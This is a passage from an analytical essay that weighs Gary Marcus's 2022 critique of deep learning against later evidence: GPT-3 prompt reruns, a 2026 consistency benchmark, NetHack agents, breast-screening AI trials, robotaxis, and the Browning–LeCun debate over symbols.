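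The remedy for hand-picking errors is to rerun every prompt. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran 80 prompts on 7 June on the version of GPT-3 then open to the public. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. They also found backsliding. Given a prompt in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly continued with "seven" in 2020 but gave 5 in 2022.

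Their rerun included Alexander's six prompts, which makes it possible to compare the two sets of results.

| Prompt | Published answer, 2020 | Alexander's result, 2022 | Davis and Marcus's result, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | A sip to test the taste (right) | Not great, but probably fine (flawed) |
| Table too wide for the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take off the legs (right) | Turn the table sideways (success) |
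| Lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court | Wears it, with an excuse for the judge (half credit) | Courts may allow it in hot weather (failure) |
| Present for Jack, who already has a top | "He will get a top" | "He will like a bottom" (wrong) | "He will make you buy him a top" (failure) |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's (right) | At the dry cleaner's (success) |
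| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | The Cremation Association | Ash makes it more bitter (right) | Ash gets into it (success) |

If a flawed answer earns half a point, Davis and Marcus's results come to 3.5 out of 6, one point less than Alexander's. Stricter grading explains part of the gap. Davis and Marcus marked one answer as a failure although it was, in their words, "fine except for the suggestion that you ask for a fork".

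Their full rerun measures the change since 2020 better than Alexander's six prompts do, but still only roughly. With samples of this size, the five-point gain has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true change could have been anything from a small decline to a gain of 18 points. About half of the 2020 runs were at temperature zero, while all the 2022 runs were at 0.7. Davis and Marcus were also using their collection for a purpose they had warned others against. They did note that the answers had become less bizarre and the errors subtler, an improvement the tally doesn't measure.

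### Whether people would pass

In a second post that week, Alexander questioned whether silly mistakes show that a model lacks a mental faculty. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He did not think five-year-olds lacked a part of the brain that adults have, since they presumably use the same mental processes less well. He suspected that the ability to model the world grows gradually out of simpler pattern-matching. If so, a model that fails some questions might be partway to developing that ability. He thought this was about as likely as not.

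The figures are less precise than they look. Alexander's strict count for GPT-3 in his first post was 9.5 out of 15, or 63%, so the child probably scored 11 out of 15. That is a lead of one and a half questions, and it comes from a single child. The comparison can't show that GPT-3 reasons as children do, but it weakens the argument that anyone who makes such errors must have no model of the world, because a five-year-old certainly has one.

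Marcus answered that he had never claimed proof, but that the repeated failures of very expensive systems were evidence that researchers should seriously consider alternatives. He also thought that human weaknesses were irrelevant. People are bad at arithmetic, but nobody should call a machine generally intelligent because it makes arithmetic errors too. This is fair as a standard for useful AI, but it doesn't justify inferring from a system's errors that it lacks a faculty.

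Later that June, Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that evaluates language models for their makers, asked people who worked for the company to continue five of the prompts that had produced the "mistakes". Of the fifteen who continued the story of the lawyer, seven had the lawyer wear trousers to court, six chose the bathing suit, and two avoided the choice. Five people continued each of three sentences about growing up somewhere and speaking a language fluently, and by Chen's count a third of the answers did not give the obvious language. In one answer, a person from Mykonos spoke Dothraki, a language invented for *Game of Thrones*. In the last prompt, someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home, and half of the listed answers had the keys somewhere other than the pub by the end of the sentence.

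Chen went too far in declaring GPT-3 the winner each time. One person wrote that the lawyer wore the bathing suit to distract the jury from the evidence, and another expected the lawyer to end up on a celebrity gossip site. These jokes work because the writers know how absurd the outfit is. In GPT-3's 2020 answer, a bailiff simply escorts the lawyer to the courtroom. Chen did show that open-ended stories are a bad way to test for common sense, because a sensible person may prefer a silly ending. His objection doesn't apply to the question about the number of frogs, which has only one right answer.

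### Sally's cow

In the spring of 2022, users discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question considerably improved GPT-3's scores on some well-known tests. This was a simple form of chain-of-thought prompting, without the worked examples that Google had used with PaLM. Marcus was suspicious and asked Davis to look into it. On his first try, Davis found a question on which the method failed. He asked when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that someone must bury the cow and that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the earliest date was nine months away.

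In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) also tried different wordings of the question. Asked when "that exact same cow" would live again, GPT-3 still gave nine months. Asked when a cow called Bess would again be eating grass and giving milk, it said she would be resurrected on Judgment Day. But when Davis asked whether Bess would ever be alive again, it correctly said she would not. He described the collection as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically", and said he had left out about ten correct answers to another story.

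The correct answer suggests that GPT-3 had the relevant fact available. Asking "when" assumes that the cow will come back, and GPT-3 answered as if it would. Writing out the steps didn't help, because the mistake was already in the question. Davis also tried telling GPT-3 to watch out for illogical questions, but it then labeled a sensible request for help with growing delphiniums illogical.

So the cow example is good evidence that step-by-step prompting was not a general fix, but weaker evidence for Marcus's view that such systems have no understanding of life and death. People accept false assumptions in questions more often than one might expect, although Marcus could fairly reply that a person who understood death would not be fooled by the word "when".

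### A missing ability or an error rate

A model that lacks an ability should fail almost every time, however one phrases the question, and should fail related questions too. If it has the ability but uses it unreliably, it should fail only some of the time. The difference matters for forecasts because better training may steadily reduce an error rate, whereas a missing ability may need a new method, as Marcus believed.

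A single answer can't distinguish ability from guessing, and sometimes a few repeats are enough to show the problem. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) recounts how a writer named Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. The responses were, in order, yes, a question about whether Smith had a television, no, and yes. An observer who stopped at the no could have reported a success, but that answer is weak evidence of ability because guessing would often produce it. A proper test has to repeat each question, vary the wording, include related questions, and compare the results with guessing.

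It also helps if the critic predicts what future models will not be able to do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Marcus for tasks that a "GPT-10" would still do badly without new ideas. Marcus chose answering subtle questions about the characters in whole novels and films. He promised to admit on YouTube that he was wrong if a larger but otherwise identical version of GPT-3 could do it. This prediction is better than any number of errors like the cranberry-juice story because a specific result would refute it, although no company was likely to build such a model.

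### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, a team at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test much closer to what the 2022 argument needed. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original and three variants that change the names, order or layout but keep the same underlying task. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

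The team chose its prompts much as Marcus and Davis had. Each prompt had to be easy to explain, easy for people to solve, and embarrassing for a model to get wrong. At least one leading model also had to fail it during the spring or summer of 2026. But the team also tested the prompts on people, and kept an original prompt only if at least three out of four solved it. It then ran every prompt six times on 18 models, nearly all of them released after the selection ended.

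On a single try, the five best models got between 96% and 98% right. The team's stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on it, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A single mistake can lower this score sharply. Suppose a model gets one prompt right in five runs out of six and the other three prompts right every time. Of the 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, only five avoid the bad one, so one mistake in 24 runs lowers the family's score from 100% to 33%.

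If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure was 86%, which means that the errors are concentrated on certain prompts. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the lost score came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. GPT-6.2 Astra's results hardly varied between tries at the same prompt. It scored 97.9% when one right answer in four tries was enough, and 97.5% when all four had to be right.

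Failing one prompt in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, close to the 77.4% it would have scored if failures within a family were unrelated. A model that lacked a broad ability, such as counting partly hidden objects, should fail several prompts in a family together. Random slips wouldn't make a model fail the same prompt every time. Most of these failures therefore seem to be caused by some detail of a particular picture or sentence, since the model can handle a slightly different version.

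Models from different companies often fail on the same detail. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three prompts caused few errors. The team checked that variant by hand for ambiguity. But the human volunteers had tried only the original prompts, so some variants may also be harder for people than they look.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models "rarely fail elementary tasks from a lack of underlying capability". Part of their evidence is that the best models got at least one of 16 answers right in nearly every family. This is weak evidence for questions about counts and colours, because a model can sometimes guess the answer. The weak link between failures in the same family is better evidence, and it counts against Marcus's idea that a general inability lies behind the individual mistakes. But in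 2020 he had already described the knowledge in neural networks as "spotty and pointillistic", and the results fit that description quite well, although the gaps are now much smaller.

The answer also differs between text and pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon spent more computation on reasoning, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. Errors that disappear with more computation are probably slips. Visual errors, which made up 73% of all wrong answers on the exam, are more likely to reflect a real weakness. Marcus and Davis's 2020 prompts were all text, and only a small part of the exam resembles them. On the exam's 18 families about reasoning and language, GPT-6.2 Astra had a strict score of 89%, with a margin of error of well over ten points.

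The model also made errors like the one about Sally's cow. In 8% of its wrong answers, it accepted a false assumption or solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had been changed. People made similar errors in the trials, where three out of four volunteers named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. The team dropped questions that so many people got wrong.

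On the originals that the team kept, a single volunteer's answer was right only 91% of the time, lower than the best models' scores on a single try. The volunteers had no calculators or other tools and answered each question once. Nobody knows how often they would have got 16 in a row right, so the 86% measures how far the best models are from perfect consistency but not whether they are less consistent than people. It also doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the team picked prompts that had made models fail. This selection makes progress hard to measure too. An original qualified if any one of five older models failed it once in four tries, and newer models would do better on many such prompts by chance, as the second GPT-3 may have done on some of Alexander's.

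## Evidence from a game contest, hospitals and roads

Marcus also took three examples from outside the laboratory. A hand-written program had beaten deep learning at the game NetHack, radiologists still had their jobs, and the makers of driverless cars had bet tens of billions of dollars on a method he distrusted. Whether a technology works is a separate question from whether it replaces people and from how much its success depends on scaling.

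### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its walls, monsters and treasure with ordinary keyboard characters. The player has to go down about 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor and get out with it. A player whose character dies must start again in a new dungeon. A winning game usually takes tens of thousands of turns, and people can take months or years to learn to win.

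*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' account of the contest, which ran from June to October 2021 and drew 483 entrants. Entrants could write rules by hand, train a neural network, or do both. One prize was for the best program without a neural network, and another was for the best program that made substantial use of one. In the final round each submission played 4,096 games, and its character changed from game to game. Some characters, such as the Valkyrie, are sturdy, while others, such as the Tourist, die easily. The organisers ranked programs by games won, then median score, then mean score. No program came close to winning a game, so the ranking depended on the median score.

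The winner, AutoAscend, used no neural network. One part of the program read the screen and tracked the map, the monsters and the hero's inventory. The other part chose among routines, called "strategies", for jobs such as exploring a level. A more urgent strategy could interrupt a less urgent one, so the program switched from exploring to fighting when a monster appeared, and to emergency healing when the hero was badly hurt.

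In a fight, AutoAscend considered 34 possible actions. It could move, strike, shoot or use a wand in any of eight directions. It could also wait, or write the word "Elbereth" on the floor, which scares off many monsters. A hand-written formula scored each action, and the program chose the one with the highest score. Its rules for food were simpler. It ate fresh, safe corpses until it was full, ate rations when it was hungry and had no such corpses, and prayed when it was about to faint, but no more than once in 500 turns. These rules helped the weaker characters a lot.

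### What "3 to 1" measured

The "3 to 1" in the essay is a ratio of median scores, not the result of a match. AutoAscend's median was 5,300 points, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category. Its mean score was close to five times as high, according to *Dungeons and Data* (2022), which describes a large collection of recorded NetHack games.

AutoAscend's median score of 5,300 is low. NetHack players consider anything under 2,000 a beginner's score, and the average in a sample of 20,000 winning games by people was 6.98 million, about 1,300 times AutoAscend's median. Even so, AutoAscend's mean score put it just inside the top 15% of the human players in *Dungeons and Data*, presumably because most people who try NetHack also die early.

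Points are also a poor measure of progress. Killing weak monsters on the first level earns points at little risk, and some entrants exploited this by keeping their characters near the top of the dungeon or by stopping a game once the score was high enough. The best neural entry's games show signs of both tactics. The margin therefore shows which program collected more points under these rules, but it is much weaker evidence of which was nearer to winning.

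That neural entry, RAPH, was a hybrid of the kind Marcus recommends. Hand-written rules determined whether it should eat, explore or fight, and a trained network controlled only the fighting. It finished ahead of every purely neural entry but behind the top three, none of which used neural networks. If the contest is evidence about methods, it favours purely symbolic methods over the hybrid, which counts against Marcus's claim that hybrids seem the best way forward.

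### What the contest could show about deep learning

AutoAscend's programmers wrote their knowledge of NetHack into its code. The purely neural entries had to learn most of it by trial and error, with the score as their main feedback. Good human players seldom learn that way, because they can read detailed guides by other players. Hambro and colleagues noted that nobody knew how best to give a trained agent this kind of knowledge, and that such agents had trouble connecting an action with a much later consequence. Marcus gave a different explanation, that winning requires reasoning about abstract relationships.

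The contest did not test scaling in the sense used in the rest of the essay. The team from Kakao Brain, a Korean company, entered the best purely neural program. It trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps on 16 graphics processors, which takes about 28 hours at the speed it reported. Entrants' programs then had to run on a machine with one graphics processor and 16 gigabytes of video memory, and play 4,096 games in about a day, or one every 21 seconds on average. GPT-3's parameters alone would take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual precision, so nobody could have entered a model of that size.

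Deep learning was also improving quickly at the game. The best neural entry's median was nearly five times that of the programs the organisers had published a year earlier, though RAPH's hand-written rules account for some of that gain. In 2021, a small team that knew NetHack could do better by writing rules than by training a network for a few days. Marcus was right about that result, but it doesn't show that a larger network, longer training or a better reward would have failed, and researchers have since tried all three.

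### Trained agents since the contest

Some of the difficulty came from the connection between the network and the game. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, published in ICLR Blogposts in 2026, showed that many trained agents could not properly see the game's menus or the items they were carrying. An agent might open a menu by accident and keep pressing keys as if it were still walking. Fixing these faults helped only modestly, so they were not the main obstacle.

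Longer training helped more when researchers also changed the method. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents for 30 billion steps, which took about two weeks. A controller in each agent chose between behaviours, such as gaining points or recovering health, and let the chosen behaviour run for a while. The agents were still improving when training stopped. Agents without this controller scored lower after the same number of steps, even when they received the same rewards.

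The reason is easier to see in a small game the team built. The hero faces a horde of zombies and has to retreat to a temple now and then to heal. Healing earns nothing for dozens of steps but allows many more kills later. The ordinary agents got stuck at about five kills, and further training didn't help. Henaff's team concluded that "scaling alone can be insufficient" for tasks like this. The remedy, though, was to train a neural network differently, without hand-written rules for fighting zombies.

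Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, extended training to 40 billion steps. Their controller could mix five rewards in different proportions: for seeing new parts of the map, going back up a level, wearing better armour, eating, and gaining experience. The agent learned to explore two branches of the dungeon, where earlier agents tended to stay in one, but it still didn't win. It also had useful hints from the rewards, because someone who knows NetHack had to decide that armour and food were worth rewarding.

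BotHack, a hand-written program, has won an older version of NetHack, though Matthews and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, only humans have ever beaten the game. According to *LuckyMera* (2023), a paper on software for building hybrid NetHack players, BotHack won mostly through a loophole that the game's developers have since closed. No program is known to have won the version used in the contest.

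### Language models in the dungeon

Unlike the 2021 networks, language models have the advantage of being trained on text about NetHack, but they still play it badly. Researchers usually measure their play with BALROG, a set of games for testing language models. Its NetHack score is based on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level a model reached, and shows how often human players who got that far went on to win. A score of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model finished a fifth of the game.

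Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that the best game on BALROG's public leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, scored 20.6%. They gave models a log of everything that had happened and let them search it with ordinary code. With the log, GPT-5.6 scored 25.7% in its best first game. They also had each agent play five games in a row and keep its log throughout. GPT-5.6's best score in five games then averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log, and its best run reached 40.8%.

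These are large gains, but the highest figures come from the luckiest runs. The five consecutive games also all started from the same random seed, which makes them more alike than five fresh games would be. Learning from deaths in similar dungeons is useful, but these games aren't quite the test of novelty that impressed Marcus in 2021.

In September 2026 a different experiment came closer to what the essay recommended. For *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 Python routines for common jobs such as exploring, fighting and picking up armour. They then had 14 language models play in three ways: choosing single game commands, choosing routines, or choosing from both. The table gives averages across the models.

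| | Single commands | Both | Routines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG score | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest level reached | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Hand-written code nearly tripled the score and cut the cost by 86%. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, reached the fourth level in 84% of its games with the code and in 3% without it. This is good evidence that a language model can do better with conventional software than alone. But even with the code, GPT-5 was a long way from winning, and the experiment didn't include GPT-6 Astra, so the benefit may be different for the newest models.

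The routines also had gaps. In one game GPT-5 walked into a vault, where a guard told it to leave its gold behind, but the team had written no routine for dropping gold. After several useless calls, the model dropped the gold with single commands, walked out and went back to exploring with the routines. A program made only of those routines would have been stuck in the vault.

AutoAscend, the 2021 winner, may still be ahead of some trained language models. The best small model that Cupiał and colleagues trained, with 4 billion parameters and the help of their routines, averaged about 1,016 points, compared with AutoAscend's median of 5,300. The comparison is rough because the characters and game limits differed. NetHack has held up better than most of the essay's examples, because neither scale nor five years of new methods has produced a program that can win the game. It gives less support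 to the case for symbols, since hand-written programs haven't beaten the current version either.

### Radiology: Hinton's forecast

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. He predicted that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals would therefore not need new radiologists. Marcus replied in Nautilus that no radiologists had been replaced, which addresses only the second prediction. A hospital might keep all its radiologists even if a program reads scans better than they do, or employ fewer because a slightly worse program is cheap.

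Hinton was wrong about jobs. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The same year, Steve Lohr of the New York Times found that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses AI heavily, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Germany's breast-screening programme is also short of radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* predicts that the workload there will rise further as guidelines extend screening to more age groups.

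Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The correction is reasonable, but his "stop training radiologists now" was advice about people's careers, and anyone who followed it missed a decade of strong demand for radiologists.

### Radiology: the Swedish trial

The best evidence on whether the software works comes from breast screening in Sweden. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. A trial called MASAI randomly assigned women to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, software first estimated the risk of cancer. Scans with low or medium risk then went to one radiologist and scans with high risk went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also gave the radiologists advice as they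 read.

The first results covered 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical decisions, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, and radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings with the software.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results, covering about 106,000 women, in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%. The remaining cancers were found between screenings. AI support did not increase false alarms.

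Detecting more cancers doesn't always help patients, because screening also finds some slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. A fall in cancers that appear between screenings would be stronger evidence of benefit. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The trial compared radiologists who had the software with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show that deep learning reads mammograms better than people do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* comes closer to testing Hinton's claim, because it compared an AI system with the first human reader on 115,973 cases. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the human reader found 7.54, but the system also flagged 6.5% of the women for further tests, against 5.5% for the human reader. That is about two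 more cancers and ten more recalls per 1,000 women. On this one task, Hinton's forecast about accuracy came more or less true, but several years late and with more recalls.

Mammograms are also unusually well suited to automated reading, because there are a great many of them, they look much alike, and the reader is searching for one disease. Marcus had pointed out in Nautilus that radiology systems relied almost entirely on images and made little or no use of the patient's written history. Much of a radiologist's work needs that history, and some of it is talking to doctors and patients. In Sweden the software took over many of the second readings. This saved labour and, because hospitals are short of staff, has mostly freed radiologists for other work.

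Scaling in the GPT-3 sense had little to do with any of this. Transpara, the software used in the Swedish trial, is a convolutional neural network, from the same broad family as the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Its makers trained it to find signs of cancer in breast images. The trial is therefore a success for deep learning in one of the high-stakes jobs where the essay had urged caution, but it is not evidence about whether bigger language models were hitting a limit. It is also one of the best demonstrations that Marcus was right to say people and machines complemented each other.

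### Driverless cars

Marcus had warned that investors in driverless cars could lose their money if scaling did not make the cars safe. Some investors did lose money. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in October 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company Cruise in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, did much better. In February 2026 it said it was giving more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Investors had just put in another $16 billion, though it is not yet clear that the investment will pay off.

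Waymo's published safety record is good. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The record is still too short to show whether its cars also reduce deaths, because American drivers as a whole have only about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Odd situations remain a problem, as Marcus said they would. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. A school bus has a stop sign that folds out from its side, so these failures closely resemble Marcus's example of the Tesla that missed a stop sign in a person's hands.

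Waymo has displaced few drivers so far. It provides 400,000 rides a week, while Uber provides more than 30 million trips a day worldwide. Waymo's success also supports scaling only in part. Its researchers reported in 2025 that their networks predict traffic better as data and computation grow, in a regular pattern much like that of language models predicting text. But the cars also depend on laser sensors, radar and detailed maps, and human staff can advise them remotely. Tesla has made a purer bet on scaling, with cameras and a large network trained on its customers' driving. When it opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat. Marcus was too gloomy about Waymo, the industry's leader, but Tesla, which best fits his description of the bet on scaling, started later and more cautiously.

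## The theoretical dispute over learned and built-in symbols

*What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, by Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, is the most developed reply to Marcus's essay. Browning and LeCun agree with him that human-like AI has to be able to manipulate symbols. They ask whether engineers must build that ability in or whether a network can learn it. Depending on the answer, a network that misses a stop sign may need better training, or it may lack something that training can't supply. The magazine Noema published their article in June 2022 and Marcus's response two months later.

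### Walls that fell

Browning and LeCun begin with the walls that earlier critics had seen. Neural networks in the 1960s could not learn non-linear functions, a problem that back-propagation solved in the 1980s. Networks were then hard to train, until simpler, more standard designs made training more reliable in the 1990s. Next they lacked data and computing power, which ImageNet and new graphics chips supplied by 2012. Critics then complained that networks needed too many hand-labelled examples, but GPT-3 learned from unlabelled text. Browning and LeCun write that the latest apparent wall is symbolic reasoning.

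The wall of the 1960s was real for the networks of the time. A unit in the simplest networks switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, where the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 and training can adjust w₁, w₂ and t. Suppose the unit should switch on only when exactly one input is 1. Then w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It must also stay off when both are 1, so w₁ + w₂ can't be greater than t. But two numbers that are each greater than a non-negative t always add up to more than t, so no amount of training could find settings that work. Researchers got past the problem by adding a hidden layer and finding a way to train it.

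Browning and LeCun call this a temporary hurdle. In April 2022, Marcus explained that the "wall" in his title meant a serious obstacle that needs a way around, and this would also count as one. Part of the disagreement is therefore about words. The history Browning and LeCun describe is good evidence that deep learning researchers find ways around obstacles, but poor evidence that scaling alone is enough, because most of the solutions involved new methods.

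They concede that scaling up won't produce human-like intelligence, that reinforcement learning isn't enough, and that current systems don't understand us. They also want research on hybrids to continue, because people should "go with what works", though they add that such work had produced no complete solution since the 1980s. They therefore accept much of Marcus's argument about scaling but almost none of his argument about symbols.

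Marcus replied in Noema that past successes are a weak reason to expect more, as investors in technology start-ups had just found out. He expected trouble specifically because networks had been unreliable on cases unlike their training data for as long as he had studied them, and he saw this as one persistent problem behind their failures in language and reasoning. This is a better argument than a general appeal to history by either side, but it depends on the problem persisting.

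### Why exact rules are hard to train

Symbolic reasoning has to be precise. A program that is vague about the order of operations will get wrong answers, because (3 − 2) − 1 is 0 while 3 − (2 − 1) is 2. Browning and LeCun describe Marcus's remedy as a hand-written module for manipulating symbols on top of a neural network. They object that such a module is not differentiable, meaning its output doesn't change smoothly when the numbers inside the network change.

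Smoothness matters because networks learn by gradient descent, which makes slight adjustments that reduce the error. Suppose a network has to multiply 3 by 4 and can send the numbers to either of two exact routines, one that multiplies and one that adds. The program multiplies if an adjustable number w is above zero and adds otherwise. If w is −1, the answer is 7, and shifting w slightly to −1.1 or −0.9 changes neither the answer nor the error. Gradient descent therefore has no basis for adjusting w in either direction.

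A smooth version would blend the two routines. Let p be a number between 0 and 1 that rises gradually with w, and let the output be 12p + 7(1 − p). When p is 0.5, the output is 9.5 and the squared error is 6.25. Raising p to 0.525 cuts the error to about 5.64, so training now has a direction in which to adjust w. But until p reaches 1, the network gives answers like 9.5, which is neither the product nor the sum.

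Browning and LeCun conclude that a module of discrete symbols is "incompatible" with deep learning. This claim is too strong, as Marcus pointed out. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes one kind of hybrid, the logic tensor network, which lets statements be partly true, with values between 0 and 1. That makes logic smooth enough to train with, though less exact. Engineers can also train a network separately and connect it to a rule-based program afterwards.

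Reinforcement learning offers another way around the problem. If the program in the example above chooses the multiplying routine with probability p, and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. This rises smoothly with w although each routine is still exact. Training can therefore improve the choice of tool without any information about how the tool works inside. It takes many attempts, however, because each reward conveys only a few bits of information, as Bengio and colleagues noted in 2021.

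LeCun himself later described part of this method in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He says that when a model's outputs are programs or mathematical proofs, "you can run and check them", so the system can rate itself. The difficulty with discrete symbols was real in 2022, but laboratories have since proved willing to accept it.

### Two theories of the mind

The dispute about machines follows a much older one about people. Nativists believe that people are born with much of their basic understanding of the world, while empiricists believe that people get most of it from experience, through a general ability to learn. Browning and LeCun place Marcus among the nativists and present the empiricist view as the one that suits deep learning.

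In the empiricist account, symbols are a late invention that human ancestors acquired gradually over the last two million years, as they cooperated more and needed specialised skills such as making tools. On this view, children learn words, numerals and maps from the people around them, and the voice in a person's head comes from that practice. Nativists hold instead that symbols start in the head, and that speech and written sums come from them.

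Both theories can explain the same mistakes. When users asked DALL-E for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. An empiricist can say that the program has partly learned to match properties with objects and needs to improve, while a nativist can say that it never grasped the structure of the sentence and was only imitating people who understand it. No single picture can show who is right, and Browning and LeCun sensibly conclude that whether people call the same failure a hurdle or a wall depends on what they already believe about symbols.

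Marcus made the question easier to test by sorting systems into three groups. Programming languages have symbol manipulation fully built in. Some systems might start without it but be able to learn it. Others can't fully acquire it even with adequate training, and he tentatively put the networks of 2022 in this group. His example was Minerva, a Google model that scored 50% on a hard high-school mathematics exam but still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers. If later networks learned to manipulate symbols reliably, they would belong in the second group, and his case against deep learning would be much weaker. We could infer less about children from such a result, since a machine might learn differently.

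He also complained that Browning and LeCun had ignored his two main arguments for inborn symbols. The first was that the simple networks he studied in *The Algebraic Mind* had failed to learn symbol manipulation, so there was no guarantee that other systems would. That was a reasonable caution in 2001, but the failure of those networks is weak evidence about later ones with different designs. The second was based on his experiment with seven-month-old infants, which suggests that people can pick up abstract patterns early and from very little data. But infants can learn a good deal in seven months.

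Marcus's argument from efficiency is better. LeCun became famous for convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors all over an image instead of learning separate ones for each spot. Engineers build in this constraint, which helps the networks learn faster. LeCun's proposed design for future AI, published that summer, also had six built-in modules. Marcus asked why LeCun accepted so much innate structure but rejected innate symbols. The question is fair, but convolution is differentiable and contains no rules of logic, so its success shows only that some built-in structure helps.

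The work of Jiayuan Mao, a computer scientist who trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers more direct evidence for built-in symbols. She described to Scientific American a system that uses a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic algorithm to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She said a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while hers needed a tenth as many and reached 92% with a hundredth. Needing fewer examples could matter a great deal in robotics, where they are hard to collect. But most questions about the world don't translate into rules as neatly as the ones in this task.

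### Whether they misstated his view

Marcus accused Browning and LeCun of a "remarkable number" of misstatements, and he was clearly right about some of them. They wrote that he considered deep learning "incapable of further progress". In Nautilus he had said only that scaling might be near its limits, and he had praised neural networks' achievements in speech recognition and photo tagging. The essay's title makes the mistake understandable, but they were replying to its argument and should have described it correctly.

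Browning and LeCun also attributed to Marcus the belief that "if you don't have symbolic manipulation at the start, you'll never have it". Marcus answered that in *The Algebraic Mind* he had thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that people learn to manipulate symbols, and had written that his evidence did "not guarantee" that the ability was innate. The 2001 passage he quotes supports him. But Browning and LeCun were right that he leaned towards built-in symbols. In Nautilus he recommended symbols as the best way to "handcraft knowledge", and engineers had designed the symbolic parts of both AlphaGo and AlphaFold2, his main examples of successful hybrids.

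Marcus gave a weaker defence against Browning and LeCun's charge that he treated symbolic reasoning as all or nothing. He replied that MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, had done quantitative reasoning with symbols. This shows that symbolic programs can handle quantities, but not whether a neural network can be partway to reasoning with symbols, which was their point. Marcus had told Scott Alexander in June that he saw "zero qualitative change" between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which does sound as if he thinks a system either has the ability or lacks it. In Noema he wrote more carefully that networks had acquired no "reliable" machinery for symbols, which allows that they may have acquired an unreliable kind.

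### Whether they rewrote history

More seriously, Marcus accused LeCun's side of changing its position and pretending otherwise. Browning and LeCun had written that everyone in deep learning considers symbolic manipulation "a necessary feature for creating human-like AI". Marcus called this a "monumental concession, if not a complete about-face", and opened his reply with a line from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* about a regime that rewrites its past. He also quoted Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor of AI, who asked of the sentence, "Was that really true a decade ago, or is it even true now?!?"

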